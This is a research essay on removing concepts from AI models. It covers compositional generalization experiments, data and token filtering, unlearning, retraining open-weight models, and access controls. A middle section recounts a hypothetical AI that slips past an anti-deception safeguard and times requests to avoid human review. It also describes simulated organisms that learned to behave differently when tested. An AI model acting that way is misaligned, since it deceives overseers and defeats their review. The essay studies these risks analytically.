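Image generators allow a more direct test, because a researcher can see which part of a combination is missing. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise from a random image. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The training pictures included only four of the eight possible combinations. A small blue triangle differed from every training picture in at least two features.

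The model learned rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the data, but at first it drew nearly everything red, the more common colour. Around the twentieth pass, it could draw blue shapes that differed by one feature from the nearest training example. Around the fortieth, it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles.

Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplication. Suppose a picture needs four parts, and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all four right with probability

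0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

When each of the four parts reaches 95%, the result is 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. A researcher who looks only at finished pictures therefore sees success rise from about one in eight to four in five, when the measured improvement in each part is from 60% to 95%.

They also give a formula for the time this takes. If a model has probability p of learning any one part at each training step and never forgets a part, the probability that it has all n parts after t steps is

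P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p at 0.1, a single part reaches 80% after 16 steps, four parts after 28, and sixteen after 41. Quadrupling the number of parts adds only 12 or 13 steps, so even a complicated combination may not lag far behind its parts. A developer who tests a model and finds a combination missing therefore has little assurance that a slightly better model will lack it too.

The experiment supports this explanation less directly than the formula suggests. Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that three classifiers gave to the right shape, colour and size, so the multiplication was partly built into the measure. The model also learned the three parts at different times, with shape and size early and colour late, and most of the sudden rise came from colour.

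A part that a model learns late can delay the whole combination, because the model's chance of getting every part right is the product of its chances on each part, which can't exceed the smallest of them. If a model gets three parts right every time and the fourth only a tenth of the time, it gets the whole picture right a tenth of the time. A developer could therefore block a combination by badly damaging the model's ability to produce just one of its parts.

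Rarity can have a similar effect. When Okawa and colleagues varied the number of large red triangles in the training data, the model learned to change shapes only after the number passed a threshold. They suggest that developers who filter out harmful images may not need to find every one. But the model began to learn colour from only about ten examples, so a safe number for one concept may be far too high for another.

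In another of the paper's experiments, the model saw every feature in training but didn't learn that size and shape can vary separately. After training on a different set of four combinations, it drew small triangles when it should have drawn small circles. Fine-tuning on the missing combinations didn't fix this, and in some cases it made the model forget combinations it already knew.

### When variety of training brings a combination back

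Later experiments measured how many combinations a model must be trained on. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small image generators on simple pictures that varied in size, position, rotation, number, colour and shape. For each pair of features, they trained models on 25%, 50% or 75% of the possible combinations and tested them on the rest. Every feature value appeared somewhere in training, so only the pairings were new. The table shows how often the models got the harder feature of each pair right in the new combinations.

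| Pair | Harder feature | 25% seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and shape | Shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Position and size | Size | 46% | 96% | 99.7% |
| Colour and number | Number | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Shape and number | Shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

In these tests, covering more combinations also meant using more pictures. Sethi and colleagues kept the total number of pictures fixed in a separate experiment with colour and shape. More combinations still helped, while more pictures of the same combinations brought no consistent gain. The models got about 40% of the new combinations right when each shape appeared in only two colours, and all of them right when each shape appeared in six or more.

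If a developer deletes one coloured shape from a varied collection of pictures, the model can still draw it because the remaining pictures are varied enough. The exception in the table is the combination of shape and number, where the models mostly drew objects that touched and merged into one.

New combinations of familiar features were much easier to generate than new values of a feature. A model trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels drew intermediate sizes correctly 96.8% of the time, but sizes outside that range only 51.5%. It failed consistently at radii of 27 pixels and above, and increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures made no real difference. Removing everything beyond a certain point on a scale from the training data may therefore work better than removing one pairing of familiar features.

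Sethi and colleagues also tested the multiplicative formula's assumption that the parts succeed or fail independently. They trained a model on size, position, shape and colour together, then asked for a size outside the training range. Accuracy on size fell to 54.6%, while the other three features stayed at 100%, as the formula assumes. When they asked for an unfamiliar position, the model never got the position right, and accuracy on shape also fell from 100% to 32%, though the model had seen all the shapes in training. One unfamiliar part can thus disrupt the others, and multiplying separately measured success rates would then overestimate how often the model gets the whole picture right.

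Models have the same problem recognising new combinations as drawing them. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations of visual concepts. Adding more kinds of concepts and more combinations to the data helped, but more data of the same kind wasn't enough. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) cites recent evidence that models controlling robots can also struggle with new combinations of skills they have already learned.

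Some apparent successes at composition may only reuse what a model learned in training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small models to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters. The operations included sorting the letters, discarding the consonants and picking out the most frequent letter. The models were then tested on sequences they hadn't seen, but an unseen sequence can give the same result as one from training. If the most frequent letter is a vowel, for instance, it doesn't matter whether the model discards the consonants before or after picking it out.

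Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. It extends paraphrase-closure from statements to procedures, since each sequence specifies the same task in another way. When they ensured that no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, the performance of models trained only on final answers fell to near zero. The separation was strict, because they counted two sequences as equivalent if the results matched for as few as 1% of inputs.

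Models did worse when operations appeared in positions, or next to other operations, that had been less common in training, whether or not the models had been trained to produce the intermediate results as well. Adding equivalent programs to the fine-tuning data of a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, also significantly improved its predictions of what unseen programs would output.

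These failures give the developer only weak evidence that a much larger model, trained on far more varied material, couldn't reassemble a removed procedure. Most of the experiments used small models and artificial data, such as strings of letters. The AI systems that proved new theorems in 2026 had to combine known techniques in ways that nobody had written down.

### Erasing a zebra from an image generator

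Suppose a developer erases zebras from an image generator that can still draw horses and stripes. A user can still get a zebra by describing one if the model can put the stripes on the horse. Okawa and colleagues found that the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when they asked for a panda in a new colour, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead. They think its training data probably had no pandas in different colours. By analogy, a generator might draw the zebra if its training images showed horses with many kinds of coat, but if every horse in them was brown, it might put a brown horse in front of a striped wall.

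An art style also consists of parts, such as a palette, a type of brushstroke and a way of arranging figures. Other styles share many of these parts, so a developer who removes an artist's name and paintings may leave most of them in place. The experiments with coloured shapes suggest that the model could combine them if it had seen each one in enough different settings. If a style depends on something that appears in no other pictures, the model would have to go beyond its training range to produce it from a description, and it is much worse at that than at combining familiar parts.

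These predictions assume a model that never saw the concept, since Okawa, Sethi and their colleagues left the missing combinations out of the training data from the start. Erasing zebras from a generator that has already learned to draw them is harder. In language models, unlearning often leaves much of the removed knowledge in the weights. If the same happens in image generators, a description may only need to retrieve the zebra the model already learned, rather than assemble one from its parts.

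The striped horse a user gets back may also not be the zebra the developer removed. A copyright holder might be satisfied if the model can produce only a rough imitation of a style.

### A disposition with no part to remove

Developers also try to remove tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive a system's operators. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that such a tendency may have no separate part to remove. He writes that deceiving people can advance an AI's objectives, and that this is a fact about the world. A system that is good at finding and using helpful facts may find that one too.

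He illustrates this with a story he calls fanciful. An AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, so some internal mechanism stops any line of reasoning that resembles deceiving the operators. The AI notices that long instructions cause delays and infers a small chance that the laboratory will be locked up for 200 years. The delays actually occur because people are reviewing the instructions, but the training also stops the AI from considering that.

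The AI then applies its ordinary methods for obstacles. It finds that delays depend on the length and novelty of the instructions and are somehow related to the operators. When its reasoning keeps stopping, it translates the problem into an abstract network of points and connections, as it has done for strategy games and routing. It searches the network and finds a plan to send the request on a particular weekday, after about a dozen smaller ones. That plan avoids careful review, but the mechanism against deception doesn't detect it because training never applied the mechanism to abstract networks.

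Each step is useful for honest work. Soares concludes that a developer could train an AI to avoid obvious deception without making it much less capable, but that training it not to combine useful methods in new ways would severely limit what it can do. The two alternatives he sees are to build an AI whose objectives really wouldn't be furthered by deception, or to understand its reasoning well enough to notice when harmless methods begin to combine into a deceptive plan.

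Mark Xu, a researcher who commented on a draft, thought most people working on the problem want to train an AI to report its own reasoning faithfully, not just penalise deceptive behaviour. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major companies who thought penalties might be enough, and that training for honest reports could fail in a similar way. Xu also asked why the AI would get around the block by translating its problem into a network instead of doing something more mundane. Soares agreed this was a fair question.

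Johnson and Anand's class slides on the essay, *Deep Deceptiveness*, highlight two replies about the AI's aims. Steven Byrnes objected that the story gives the AI a strong goal, solving the biology problem, but only a reflex to avoid deceptive thoughts. If the AI also had an equally strong goal of being honest, it would use its intelligence to look for subtle deception in its own plans and remove it. Daniel Kokotajlo similarly proposed that the AI check whole plans for deception, including any plan to find a loophole in that check. The AI might still come across a deceptive plan by accident, but it wouldn't be searching for one.

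Another commenter doubted that two such goals would last, because an AI that keeps finding honesty in the way of its work might come to treat honesty as an obstacle. Byrnes agreed that this could happen but denied that it must. He gave the example of an agent that tries to maximise

log(A) + log(B)

where A and B measure its success at two goals. As either falls towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the agent never sacrifices one goal completely for the other. The example shows that a stable balance is possible, but it doesn't tell developers how to produce one. Byrnes himself warned that punishing deception also punishes getting caught, and that an AI might learn to avoid only the latter.

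Simulated evolution offers a rough parallel to Soares's story. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a follow-up essay, describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He paused the simulation after each mutation, measured the new organism's rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms eventually evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. Nobody had given them a tendency to deceive, and they had no thoughts for a censor to block. But selection directly favoured the organisms that passed the test, whereas Soares's AI arrives at its plan by combining methods that training had rewarded for other reasons.

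Soares's argument holds only if the parts of a deceptive plan survive training, the AI combines them, and the safeguard misses the result. It is very plausible that the parts survive, since planning and looking at a problem from another angle are useful nearly everywhere. It is less certain that the AI would combine them, because the models in these experiments often failed to combine parts they had. A safeguard missing the result would resemble what happens in unlearning, where suppressing an answer in one form often leaves it available in another.

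But Soares's AI can try more than once. If each attempt to assemble a plan has the 13% chance of success from the earlier example, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. The multiplicative formula also fits his warning that a weak AI's apparent honesty is weak evidence about a stronger one, because a small improvement in every part can greatly improve the whole.

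The experiments don't show whether an AI would look for such a plan, because the models received explicit instructions. Lake and Baroni's networks received a command to jump twice, and Okawa's models received a request for a small blue triangle. In Soares's story, nobody asks for deception, and the AI arrives at it only because deception is useful for its goal. Byrnes's objection is about that goal, so an AI could be capable of assembling a deceptive plan and still have no reason to do it.

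## Leaving the concept out of the training data

Data filtering means taking text on a whole subject out of the training data before training begins. Researchers did the same with pictures when they left small blue triangles out of the training data for image generators, which learned to draw them anyway. Unlearning often leaves the knowledge in the weights, but if a filter works, the model never has it. The concept can then return only if somebody supplies it or the model works it out from what it did learn.

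But the developer first has to find the text to leave out. This is harder than finding parallel text, because a page that teaches a dangerous subject may look much like one that teaches a harmless subject.

### How a filter works

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on data that contains nothing about the leap-year rule. The training data may contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check with a large language model at a reasonable cost. So the developer starts with a list of keywords, such as "leap year", "Gregorian" and "29 February". A program can search for these with very little compute, and most documents contain none of them. Documents that contain a keyword go to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, which estimates the probability that a document explains the rule. The developer chooses a threshold and deletes every document that scores above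 it.

Both stages make mistakes. A biography of a singer born on 29 February may contain two keywords and explain nothing. A puzzle book may teach the rule without using any of the keywords, in which case the classifier never sees it. Two numbers measure these errors:

precision = unwanted documents deleted / all documents deleted

recall = unwanted documents deleted / all unwanted documents

Suppose 50 documents in a collection of 1,000 explain the rule. With a high threshold, the filter deletes 60 documents, of which 40 explain it, so precision is 67% and recall is 80%. With a low threshold, it deletes 250 documents, including 49 of the 50, so precision falls to 20% and recall rises to 98%. The low threshold leaves one explanation in the data instead of ten, but it deletes 201 harmless documents instead of 20. Which threshold is better depends partly on how many explanations a model must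 be trained on before it learns the rule.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter of this kind for biology related to weapons. They compiled a list of 6,178 keywords by using a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the subject. Any document with at least two keywords went to a classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. About 92% of the web documents did not need to go to the classifier. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

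In tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. More than a third of the test documents were on the unwanted subject, far more than in ordinary web text, so the list's precision on the web was probably much lower. The list alone flagged 8.42% of the web documents. Deleting only the flagged documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be unwanted removed 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly right, about nine in ten of the flagged web documents were harmless.

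O'Brien and colleagues preferred losing harmless text to missing unwanted text, so they usually set the threshold at about 1% instead of 50%. Recall may be lower than 98% on text unlike the scientific papers that supplied most of their examples, though they had a language model rewrite some papers as lectures, articles and exams to add variety. Their web data was in English, so they didn't test whether a filter can find the same content in other languages.

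### What the filtered models didn't know

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data. For another, they deleted every document that the keyword list flagged, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase with more scientific and instructional text. For a third, they kept flagged documents in the final phase if the classifier cleared them, which reduced the share removed from that phase to 5.0%.

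O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice quiz on relatively harmless facts that specialists chose as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The quiz has a serious flaw, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three larger models that saw the answer options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three got right this way, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model was given each answer separately and a program compared the probabilities the model assigned to them.

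| Training data | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, with classifier in final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when each answer was scored separately, but scored 9 or 10 points above chance when the prompt included all the options. The extra points may have come from shortcuts that the three larger models missed, general biology knowledge, or text that got past the filter. When the researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra practice on other multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain why the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one.

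The unfiltered model had not learned much of this material either. Llama 3.1, a model of similar size with much more training, scored 64.6% on the same 868 questions, so the filter only had to prevent a fairly modest amount of learning. The quiz also tests factual knowledge, which is very different from the ability to help somebody do harm.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the subject to the training data, hoping that misinforming the model would make it safer than filtering alone. It didn't, and it often raised the model's quiz scores. They suspect that even false text that resembled biology helped the model guess.

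### Teaching the model what it missed

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on the subject its developer left out. Methods applied after training offer little protection against this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the best of these methods were undone in independent tests within several hundred steps of training.

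The filtered models were retrained for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, including papers that the quiz's writers had drawn their questions from. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as the existing methods applied after training.

Another of their tests is better evidence that the knowledge was absent. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to the quiz. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on an unwanted subject, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. Training on unrelated text can raise quiz scores only by uncovering knowledge that a model still has.

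Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and training on that much text takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get, and note that the quiz and its accompanying document collections cost more than $200,000 to make. But those collections cover a broad subject, and someone who wants a single procedure may need far less. The researchers acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to what a model learns from it.

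### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting a whole document to remove one unwanted sentence wastes the rest of the text. In "Anna was born in 1900, which was not a leap year because 400 does not divide it, and grew up in Leeds," a developer could cut the clause about leap years and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text this way while trying to preserve biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

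Rathi and Radford's classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents. A filter that worked on whole documents flagged only 18% of them, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. The filter therefore removed as much harmless text as medical text and still left medical passages in the rest. Even short passages can matter, as Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from brief quotations in English documents.

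A token filter needs a label for every token, and the right label depends on context, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. To get labels, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They identified 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if at least two were strongly active. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activity, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". Finally, they trained a small classifier to predict these labels from a token and the text on both sides of it.

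They set its threshold to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the leap-year example, the high threshold has an F1 of 0.73 and the low threshold only 0.33, because F1 counts lost harmless text as heavily as missed unwanted text. A regulator worried about weapons might well prefer the low threshold anyway.

Token filtering can use masking or removal. With masking, the model still sees the medical words, but training doesn't adjust its weights to predict them. Removal also replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. For the same loss of medical ability, both methods did less damage to biology than document filtering did. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about chance. It slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on subjects further from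 medicine.

The models' written answers to health questions also got much worse. Rathi and Radford report about a tenfold drop in correctness in one part of their paper and up to a twentyfold drop in another. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one filtered model explained that a cold is "a lack of heat", because the filter had removed the illness but left the word's other meaning.

Someone still has to decide what the subject includes. Rathi and Radford counted human physiology, virology and neurology as medicine but left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. They based these choices mostly on the topics in the exams they later used as tests. That was sensible for an experiment, but it means the filter and the tests defined medicine in much the same way, and users would have no reason to follow that definition when asking questions.

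### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford's most striking result is that token removal slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000 in their largest models, compared with about 30 for document filtering. To calculate this, they first measured how loss on medical text falls as unfiltered models receive more training computation. The loss L roughly follows a power law,

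L = k · C^(−α)

where C is the computation and k and α are constants. They then took a filtered model trained with computation C_f, and estimated the computation C_b with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. The slowdown is C_f / C_b.

For example, suppose every tenfold increase in computation lowers an unfiltered model's loss by a fifth. Its loss is 5 with 1 unit of computation, 4 with 10 units, 3.2 with 100 and 2.56 with 1,000. If a filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 4, an unfiltered model would have reached that loss with only 10, so the slowdown is a factor of 100. Because loss falls slowly with computation, even a moderate difference in loss means a very large slowdown.

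The figure of 7,000 is also less certain than it looks. Rathi and Radford say their models span two orders of magnitude in computation, but a factor of 7,000 is nearly four, so the estimate seems to require extending the line for unfiltered models well below the smallest one they trained. Token filtering did better than document filtering at every size they tested, so that comparison doesn't depend on the exact number.

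The slowdown also doesn't measure how much training it would take to put medicine back. It is measured on models that learn from whatever medical text the filter missed, whereas someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model can use as much medical text as they can collect. Rathi and Radford also tested fine-tuning, comparing filtered models with models treated with the unlearning method RMU. To match the unfiltered model's loss on medical text, the largest model needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as many after masking, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

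The last figure is much less encouraging than the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering, but the two experiments measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues looked at quiz scores during retraining, while Rathi and Radford counted the tokens needed for full recovery. After RMU, the model's loss fell steeply within the first few steps, so that count does not show how quickly most of the protection disappeared.

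Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford began masking 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective than masking from the start. A developer who discovers a dangerous subject in the data halfway through a training run may have to restart the run.

### Does ignorance make refusal harder?

A model that has never read about a dangerous subject might fail to recognise a dangerous request about it. There is some evidence for this from work on toxic language, where several groups have found that models trained on less toxic text can be harder to train to handle toxic requests properly.

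Rathi and Radford found that filtering medicine out of the training data could make a model better at refusing health questions. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, then tested them on new questions. After token removal, the model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in other refusals. After masking, the model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. After document filtering, it refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

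A model can apparently learn to refuse medical questions by distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This wouldn't work for toxic language, because an insult may consist entirely of common words. The internal activity of filtered models also didn't reliably indicate whether a medical text was about neurology or infectious disease, so a developer probably couldn't train such a model to refuse questions about one but answer questions about the other.

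O'Brien and colleagues draw a broader distinction between knowledge and propensities. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a filter can keep a model from learning it. A propensity, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can pick it up from almost any kind of text. They tested this on 1.7-billion-parameter models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Filtering made the models only slightly more resistant to retraining and considerably easier to mislead with examples in the prompt.

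The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes filtering as better suited to broad domains than to narrow behaviours. Casper and colleagues agree that it can work for an entire field of science or engineering, but cite evidence that it does not work for simple propensities or niche scientific topics. The difficulty with niche topics is a problem for regulators, because a weapon recipe is one. To keep a model from learning it, the developer may have to remove much of the surrounding field, including knowledge that doctors or students need. Attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge in hacking, and Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses at all.

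### The open-book test

Filtering can't stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt. To test whether filtered models could use such information, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the filtered subject. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, as we would expect from Shumailov and colleagues' argument, because they could still read and use facts they hadn't learned in training.

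This was an easy test of recovery, because the abstract contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a model could find such a passage with a search tool, a person could use the same tool to find it. It would be more worrying if a model could find the right paper and apply it to a problem the user couldn't solve. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, so a model that knows nothing about a subject might also be bad at searching for answers about it. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

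Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. Peng and colleagues saw the same effect after RMU and called it a defect, but here it complements the filter, because the filter keeps the facts out of the weights and circuit breaking interferes with reading them from the prompt. No combination of safeguards withstood retraining and the open-book passages together. For a company that keeps its weights private, a filtered model's ability to use information in the prompt can be useful, because the company could supply the missing knowledge only to users it trusts.

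### Showing a computer program to a model from 1930

Some researchers have trained models only on text written before a certain date, which leaves out every later idea at once. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its training data included books, newspapers, patents and court cases, but ideally nothing about digital computers. For comparison, the project also released a model trained on modern text, with identical architecture and training computation according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*.

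Levine and colleagues gave a series of such historical models, along with their modern twins, a standard Python programming test. The prompt contained a few example programs, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, and every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For the best of these solutions, the prompt showed a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

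That edit is small but correct, and Levine and colleagues take it as a sign that the model understood what an inverse is. The idea of an inverse is much older than 1931, so the model could have learned it from its training text and applied it to a notation it had never seen. This fits the tiger example, in which a model recovers a missing concept from parts it still has. But the historical models were given only examples of programs, with no instruction in programming, and they could do little beyond slight variations on those examples. Larger models did better, though the improvement was slow.

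Transcription errors, rather than missing concepts, may explain part of the weakness. Text from before 1931 has to be scanned and transcribed, and ordinary transcription software makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, models trained on the software's output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

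The date filter also let some later text through, even though a document's date should be much easier to check than its subject. An old book may have a modern introduction, or a catalogue may give the wrong year. An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of the model clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The larger version also contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

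Fine-tuning can let in later ideas as well. Levine and colleagues used modern AI models to rate their model's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter and fine-tuned their 7.24-billion-parameter model on answers restricted to vocabulary found in historical documents. They also built a test from 2,344 events to check the model's knowledge and whether it stops at the cutoff date.

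### Larger models and harmless text

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering grew more effective as models got larger. They warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, and they call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion.

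Two results already give some reason to take the warning seriously. When Briakou and colleagues deleted translated text, their larger model lost much less of its ability to translate than their smaller one. Translation may be a special case, since models can learn much of what it requires from separate texts in each language, while much of medicine consists of facts that a model has to read somewhere. Casper and colleagues also cite a report that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed or how, so it is hard to tell whether the model's size or a poor filter caused such a failure.

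Rathi and Radford reversed some of their classifier's labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text can compensate for a poor classifier, and larger models were better at learning the wanted subjects from the text that remained. But the more text the researchers removed, the worse the models did on everything.

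Even a perfect classifier would leave text that implies the missing concept without mentioning it, as Treutlein and colleagues warned. A filter for the leap-year rule might delete every explanation of it but keep dated newspapers from 1900 and 2000, which show that only 2000 had a February 29. Casper and colleagues treat it as unresolved whether models can acquire dangerous abilities from harmless data in realistic conditions, and if so, how much data they need and how this changes with scale.

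Rathi and Radford suggest possibly improving the filter by estimating how much each piece of text contributes to an unwanted ability, and filtering on that instead of on the text's subject. Such a filter might find the old newspapers. It might also flag lessons on division, which a model needs for the leap-year rule and many other things.

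## Removing knowledge or controlling its use

A filter that deleted every lesson on division would keep a model from working out the leap-year rule, but few people would want that model. Dual-use knowledge raises the same difficulty, because the virology that might help somebody build a weapon also helps people make vaccines. A developer can instead leave such knowledge in the model and limit who may use it, for what purposes, and with what checks.

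### The case for control

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that harm depends on what people do with a model's output, which changing the weights cannot determine. Suppose a user already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks a model about a single reaction in it. The answer is harmless on its own, but it may be the one piece the user was missing. To remove every possible missing piece, a developer would have to remove even high-school chemistry, since a person can derive formulas for toxic molecules from it. A model that proposes new drugs raises a similar problem. It is meant to make drug discovery easier for people with less expertise, and only laboratory tests and trials can show which of its molecules are safe.

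They also separate removal, which takes data out of a model's training data, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Neither guarantees the other. They suspect that most people who ask for unlearning really care about outputs. One of their examples is weak, though. They point out that a model could still generate a deleted telephone number because it has learned the format, but its chance of matching ten random digits is negligible.

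A filter that suppresses a concept has to recognise it, so a company that removes the concept from its model may need to keep it in the filter.

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion. They think unlearning suits specific, identifiable data much better than capabilities, which can arise from combinations of harmless knowledge, and they call for access controls on dual-use subjects. They also suggest, though they don't measure it, that dangerous knowledge can help a model avoid harm. For example, a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to notice them in new code. Ignorance doesn't always weaken a safeguard, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models could get better at refusing medical questions, but refusing a whole subject takes less knowledge than spotting a flaw in a program.

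The last argument is that anyone who can explain a removed concept in a prompt can restore it. Bogen and colleagues compare this with computer scientist Ed Felten's "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer", the belief that someone could build a computer that does everything except harmful things. They give the example of a toaster, which can't design a bioweapon but can do little besides make toast. They advise judges and regulators to expect reasonable efforts from developers instead of perfect results.

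The comparison with a general-purpose computer proves less than it seems to. The computer can run any program, but someone has to supply it, and a model likewise has to be given whatever it can't work out.

### The case for removal

A company can control the use of a model that it runs itself. It can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw a version that turns out badly. Casper and colleagues give an example from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because people can keep using the copies they already have, and nobody can monitor those copies centrally.

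This also limits what companies can achieve by controlling the use of models they keep private. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading ones. If that gap holds, checks on the users of a leading model restrict access to a dangerous ability for about that long, unless the developers of open-weight models remove the ability from theirs.

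Removal also works best against people who know little. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A novice who can't describe a procedure gains nothing from a model's ability to follow a description of it. This argument is weaker if the model can search for the description itself or deduce the procedure from what it still knows.

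Removing a concept may be worthwhile even if somebody can reverse it. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical method can at best make this sufficiently difficult. If recovery takes a lot of money, data or patience, people who lack these still can't do it.

But one person can retrain an open-weight model and upload the result for everyone. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer therefore has to make recovery too difficult for anyone who would share the result, which is much harder than deterring the average user.

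Safeguards on use also fail, and when they do, a model that lacks the knowledge can reveal less.

### Checking who is asking

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, takes up the criticisms in both papers and proposes verifying users. A vaccine researcher and someone with bad intentions could both ask, in exactly the same words, which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A system that sees only the words will therefore sometimes refuse the researcher or answer the other person. Explanations in the chat don't help much, because users can make them up.

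Under the proposal, a developer and outside experts sort sensitive material into categories and choose a check for each. In the example for pathogen biology, anyone can ask about basic knowledge, but users must prove their identity to ask about gene-editing protocols and hold a biosafety certificate to ask about details of viral surface proteins. Proof of identity would have a one-time cost of less than $2 per user.

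Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, while an existing filter wrongly refuses about 0.5%. Nearly all of the burden would fall on the biologists, doctors and students who ask such questions, so the average understates the effect on them. The proposal also links people's real names to what they ask, and it could exclude researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates. Wybitul hasn't tested it, and concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs.

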